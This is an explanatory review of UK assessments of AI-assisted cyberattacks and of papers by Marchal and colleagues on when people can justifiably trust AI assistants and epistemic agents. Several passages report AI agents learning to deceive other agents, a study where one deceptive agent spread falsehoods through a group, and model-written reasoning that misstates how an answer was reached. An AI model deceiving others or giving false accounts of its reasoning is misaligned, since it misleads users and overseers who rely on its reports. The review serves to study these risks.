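ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* describes an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that looks ahead to 2027. The NCSC expected most groups to use or adapt existing AI models, and only highly capable states to have the resources to build their own for attacks. It also forecast that AI would improve existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors".

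So far that forecast has held up. On 24 November 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed such a rise since September. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The evidence is very recent, since three weeks earlier *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws.

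In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals. This is close to what Marchal and colleagues wrote about manipulation and fraud in 2024, that AI made old tactics more effective by changing their cost.

However, the new attacks show that the 88 per cent figure is no reason for reassurance once AI systems' ordinary abilities include hacking. These attackers use AI against other people's computers, so under the 2024 taxonomy they are exploiting a system's abilities, not attacking an AI system. A wave of AI-assisted hacking would therefore raise the figure, even though it might do far more damage than most of the original 191 cases.

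In an account of the AI company Anthropic's first year of threat intelligence, the law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that most would-be attackers used to lack the expertise to carry out a complete cyberattack, and that this barrier is weakening. How sophisticated an attacker seems has therefore become a less reliable sign of how dangerous they are. The firm also cites Verizon data showing that the share of security breaches that began with an exploited software flaw rose from 20 to 31 per cent in a year, although the increase does not by itself show how much AI contributed. The paper's emphasis on low-skill misuse still looks right, but in 2024 such misuse suggested mostly crude fakes and scams, whereas by late 2026 an unskilled person could attempt something much more serious.

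None of this updates the ranking of goals, because the NCSC monitors cyberattacks, not fabricated images of politicians. A new collection of cases would be needed to show whether opinion manipulation is still the most common goal.

On 1 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The institute had not planted a flaw for them to find. Shevlane and colleagues had called for this kind of dangerous-capability test, which shows what attackers could do with such models but does not record actual misuse. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and fix known flaws within hours, which would limit the harm without changing the models.

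## When people should trust AI as a source of knowledge

Some of the scams in the misuse study worked because a victim trusted a voice or face that AI had faked. People can also misplace their trust in an AI system that nobody is misusing, for example by following confident but wrong medical advice. Marchal has worked on two papers about when people have good reason to trust such systems, one on assistants and the other on agents that produce and spread knowledge.

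### Felt trust and justified trust

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), on which Marchal was the third of six authors, is about AI assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user, such as organising a party or managing money. It distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing being trusted.

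People can trust AI for poor reasons. Studies the team reviewed found that human-like behaviour tends to make people trust a machine, sometimes even when it is unreliable. Trust is justified when a user has good evidence that the system is trustworthy, though the user can still be wrong. For example, someone who reads a careful independent audit of an assistant has good reason to trust it, even if the auditors missed a serious fault.

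In this account, justified trust rests on competence, which means being able to do what the user expects, and alignment, which means acting in line with the user's values and interests. Users need both competence and alignment from the assistant and from its developer. Manzini and colleagues gave the example of an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend who knows their tastes, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. It might be very good at booking flights, so testing its competence would not reveal the problem.

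To judge an assistant's competence and alignment, users need evidence about its design, its developer's practices and outside oversight. The team wanted outside oversight partly because a company's commercial goals can conflict with its users' interests. Good evidence also reduces the need for trust, because users can check claims for themselves. Few users will read technical documentation, however, so in practice many would trust auditors and regulators instead.

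The argument also forms a chapter of a much longer report, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024). Marchal was the third of four authors on that chapter and the first author of another, on misinformation. The misinformation chapter describes four risks. People may believe false statements from an assistant they trust, and an assistant that adapts to its user may harden the user's political views. Large amounts of plausible but low-quality text could make reliable information harder to find. Propagandists could also use assistants to try to influence people one at a time, which may be harder to detect than a public campaign. The size of these risks is uncertain because, as Marchal and her co-authors acknowledged, researchers had not settled whether online misinformation shapes political beliefs.

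### Agents that change what others know

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (March 2026), Marchal and colleagues moved from assistants that serve one user to agents whose work affects what everyone else can know. They define an epistemic AI agent ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge) as one that can both pursue goals such as finding something out or avoiding error without sustained human input, and actively change the information environment around it. Examples would include a scientific agent that designs experiments and adds the results to a shared database, and an archivist agent that reorganises a library's records and so affects which ones people can easily find.

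The paper proposes how such agents and the institutions around them ought to work, and reports no experiment. Much of it is about agents the team expected to see in future, though they also cited an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of published American news articles.

Their argument starts from the fact that people depend on one another for knowledge. Nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so people rely on scientists, journalists and other experts, who also rely on one another. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes research teams in which no single member can vouch for the whole result. Members have to trust their colleagues to be careful and honest, and training and peer review help keep that trust reasonable.

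AI agents are taking over some of this work, and they depend on one another too. An agent that summarises the news may draw on articles that other agents wrote. Marchal and colleagues conclude that people need grounds for trusting agents, as they do for trusting human experts.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers would reject that conclusion on the grounds that AI systems have no justified beliefs and so cannot be epistemic agents in the way that people are. Marchal and colleagues do not try to settle this, but argue that agents' effects on people and other agents are what matters for ethics and safety. This is a good answer because a false medical summary can mislead a doctor whether or not the system that wrote it believes anything.

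It does not address Koskinen's objection, which is about responsibility. Koskinen finds convincing an account of trust in which only someone who can answer for their actions can betray a colleague, so scientists can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. They may rely on an instrument if somebody understands how it works, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. But many AI systems reach their results in ways that nobody fully understands. In *Foundation models for research*, Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) also reserve trust for people and organisations, so that it stays clear who is responsible.

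Manzini and colleagues had replied to earlier versions of this objection. They argued that people can trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting those who built and tested it, and that AI systems are too unpredictable for "reliance" to be the right word. The second argument is weak because unpredictability is a reason to depend less on a system, whatever the dependence is called. The first is stronger, but it places the moral part of trust in people, which is close to what Bruynseels and colleagues want. The choice of word therefore matters less than Koskinen's practical problem that those who take responsibility for a system may be unable to explain its results.

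### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

Marchal and colleagues set three conditions for a trustworthy epistemic agent. The first is competence that others can verify. Experts would test agents in each field, and agents would have to meet an agreed standard before wide release. An agent should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and to explain why experts disagree. It should also keep its knowledge consistent as facts change. If it learns that there is a new pope, it should reconsider what it says about the Catholic Church's views. It should also be able to judge the reliability of other agents whose information it uses.

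The second condition is falsifiability, which means that an agent presents its claims so that others can check them and, if they are wrong, refute them. On request, it would list its evidence and tools, explain how it weighed conflicting sources, and state what would overturn its conclusion. The team compare this to the methods section of a scientific paper.

Many models write out their reasoning step by step, but research that Marchal and colleagues cite found that this text can be a plausible justification for an answer the model reached in some other way. They accept this finding and hope that interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings, will one day let auditors check whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning. They warn, however, that interpretability methods may not work on the largest models.

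This problem damages some parts of the proposal more than others. Even without knowing how the agent chose a medical trial, a reader can confirm that the trial exists and found what the agent reports. But the reader cannot tell whether the agent ignored three trials that found the opposite, and a false account of its reasoning could hide that.

Even an honest explanation may not help. The team cite evidence that people sometimes ignore complex explanations, or trust a system more just because it offers one. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, object that existing accounts, including the one by Marchal and her co-authors, do not focus on whether a particular user has good grounds for relying on a particular answer. They argue that a user who is given a citation must also be able to tell whether the source supports the specific claim, and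 to challenge the answer if it does not. They also want systems to make their limits clear and to respect what users already know from experience.

Karnatak and colleagues identify a real gap, because an agent's record of its evidence could be excellent and still make sense only to a specialist. But they also offer principles without a way to measure them, so their framework is no better tested than the one they criticise.

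The third condition is epistemic virtue. An agent should behave as an honest and careful person would, by avoiding false statements, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its views when the evidence changes. As with beliefs, Marchal and colleagues judge virtue by reliable behaviour rather than inner states. Groups of agents add a problem, because an agent may learn that deceiving others is the best way to reach its goal. The team suggest penalising an agent during training if it succeeds by misleading a person or another agent.

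### A company collapse that agents make look true

Marchal and colleagues describe a case in which someone asks an AI agent to report on the mood of the market. The agent collects social media posts, including a fictional story that a company is about to collapse, and reports the story as news. Other AI systems then spread the report. Someone who checks the story may find many sources that repeat it, all based on the same piece of fiction.

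All three conditions would help. A competent agent would question the source, an honest one would say the story was unconfirmed, and a record of the evidence would lead back to the original post. However, one careful agent cannot stop the others from repeating the story, so enough of the agents in the chain would have to meet the conditions.

Later experiments support the worry. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents that had to pool scattered evidence. Honest groups could recover the facts, but a single deceptive agent holding key evidence did serious damage, and honest agents could keep repeating the falsehood after the deceiver left. Adding observers with no first-hand evidence weakened agreement on the false answer, but left the group uncertain rather than correct. The study recommends separating first-hand evidence from repetition and checking whether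 sources are independent, which is much of what Marchal and her co-authors want agents to do.

Whether a group of AI models reaches a false consensus depends heavily on the model. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested populations of small open models. The group ended up accepting false claims in 83 per cent of simulated runs with Qwen-7B and 88 per cent with Gemma-4B. Four other models rejected the false claims, although one of them also tended to reject true ones. Larger models may behave differently. Both studies provide evidence about the danger, but neither tests the safeguards that Marchal and her co-authors propose.

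The case is hardest when agents act on the story. Marchal and colleagues point out that agents could make trades that seem to confirm a false prediction. If they sell the company's shares and the price falls, later reports of a falling price are true. A record of sources could show that the panic began with fiction, but the company would already have suffered damage.

### Credentials, provenance records and knowledge sanctuaries

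Human experts get part of their credibility from institutions such as peer review, and Marchal and colleagues argue that AI agents need institutions too. They propose giving each agent a credential, a secure digital identity that could list its owner or developer, the model it runs on and the model's main training data. Websites and databases could then limit what the agent may do.

A provenance record would stay attached to a piece of content. Its cryptographic signatures, which are hard to forge, would show who created the content, with what technology and on whose authority. A watermark provides less detail, mainly showing that AI made something. In the company case, provenance records could show that all fifty reports came from one post.

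The labels would not show whether the post was true, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. The system would also have large gaps if major developers refused to join, and people could then dismiss a genuine photograph because it lacked a label.

Provenance records also threaten privacy, since governments or companies could use them to track who wrote what. The team responds that designers should consider context and put individual rights first, but this goal doesn't really solve the problem. The records are useful because they connect content to someone accountable, and that connection could also expose an anonymous critic of a government.

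The conflict is probably smaller inside a closed group whose members know one another. *Symposium* (2026) proposes a shared record for communities of AI scientist agents, for use in a single laboratory, project or company. Newer agents could use it to reassess the work of earlier, less capable ones.

*Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) makes a complementary proposal that an agent's own memory should store information with its source, its date and a note of anything that has replaced it. Suppose an agent's instructions are to email a supplier after confirming approval, but a manager has since withdrawn the approval. If the agent's memory does not record the change, the agent cannot tell that the approval no longer stands. Shen, who works at Microsoft, is making an argument about design and has not tested it.

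The best-known threat to shared knowledge in the 2026 paper is a flood of synthetic text. The team proposes countering it with "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of human-checked scientific, historical and cultural knowledge maintained by libraries, universities and heritage organisations. People and agents could consult them when they doubted what they found elsewhere. The sanctuaries would help little in the company case, because a carefully checked archive cannot contain the latest news. The team's call to invest in public-interest journalism seems more useful there.

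### What users want and what is good for them

Even accurate agents could weaken people's own reasoning if people come to depend on them, an effect Marchal and colleagues call cognitive deskilling. Someone who has a chatbot write every summary may lose practice at working out what matters in a text. An agent that solves problems before its user notices them could also weaken the user's curiosity.

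The team therefore want agents to serve people's long-term interest in understanding things as well as their immediate requests. An agent given a student's notes might ask what the student thinks of the structure, if the student wants that kind of help, instead of offering to write the essay. The team cite early studies of how AI affects thinking, but acknowledge that deskilling may take years to appear. Some users will also resent an agent that makes them work harder, and the team leave open how much extra effort an agent can require before it becomes paternalistic.

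A similar conflict arises when a user sincerely wants to explore Flat Earth theory. An agent that only follows the user's wishes might give a detailed and sympathetic account that could make the theory seem respectable. Marchal and colleagues suggest fixed limits for all agents, such as refusing to incite violence or to create a clear and immediate risk to public health. Within those limits, an agent would add context that matters to society and leave the user in control. In this case, the user would get the account and a plain statement that the evidence refutes the theory.

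This seems right. An agent can accurately explain what believers think without claiming they are correct, so the request doesn't conflict with truthfulness.

Flat Earth is an easy case because the evidence is overwhelming. On other questions, people dispute what counts as good evidence and who should decide. Marchal and colleagues recognise that standards of evidence vary between cultures, and they want experts, educators and communities to help set them so that AI developers do not impose their own. This outside input is especially important because the whole team worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research. But public participation does not guarantee agreement, and a majority could still overrule a minority's view of what counts as knowledge.

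The team also suggest a marketplace in which users choose between AI models with different approaches to knowledge. Choice would limit the power of any single authority, but many people might choose a model that agrees with them and end up in the "epistemic silo" that the paper warns about. The team would require independent tests and clear labels to help users choose well, but somebody would still have to decide what should score well in those tests.
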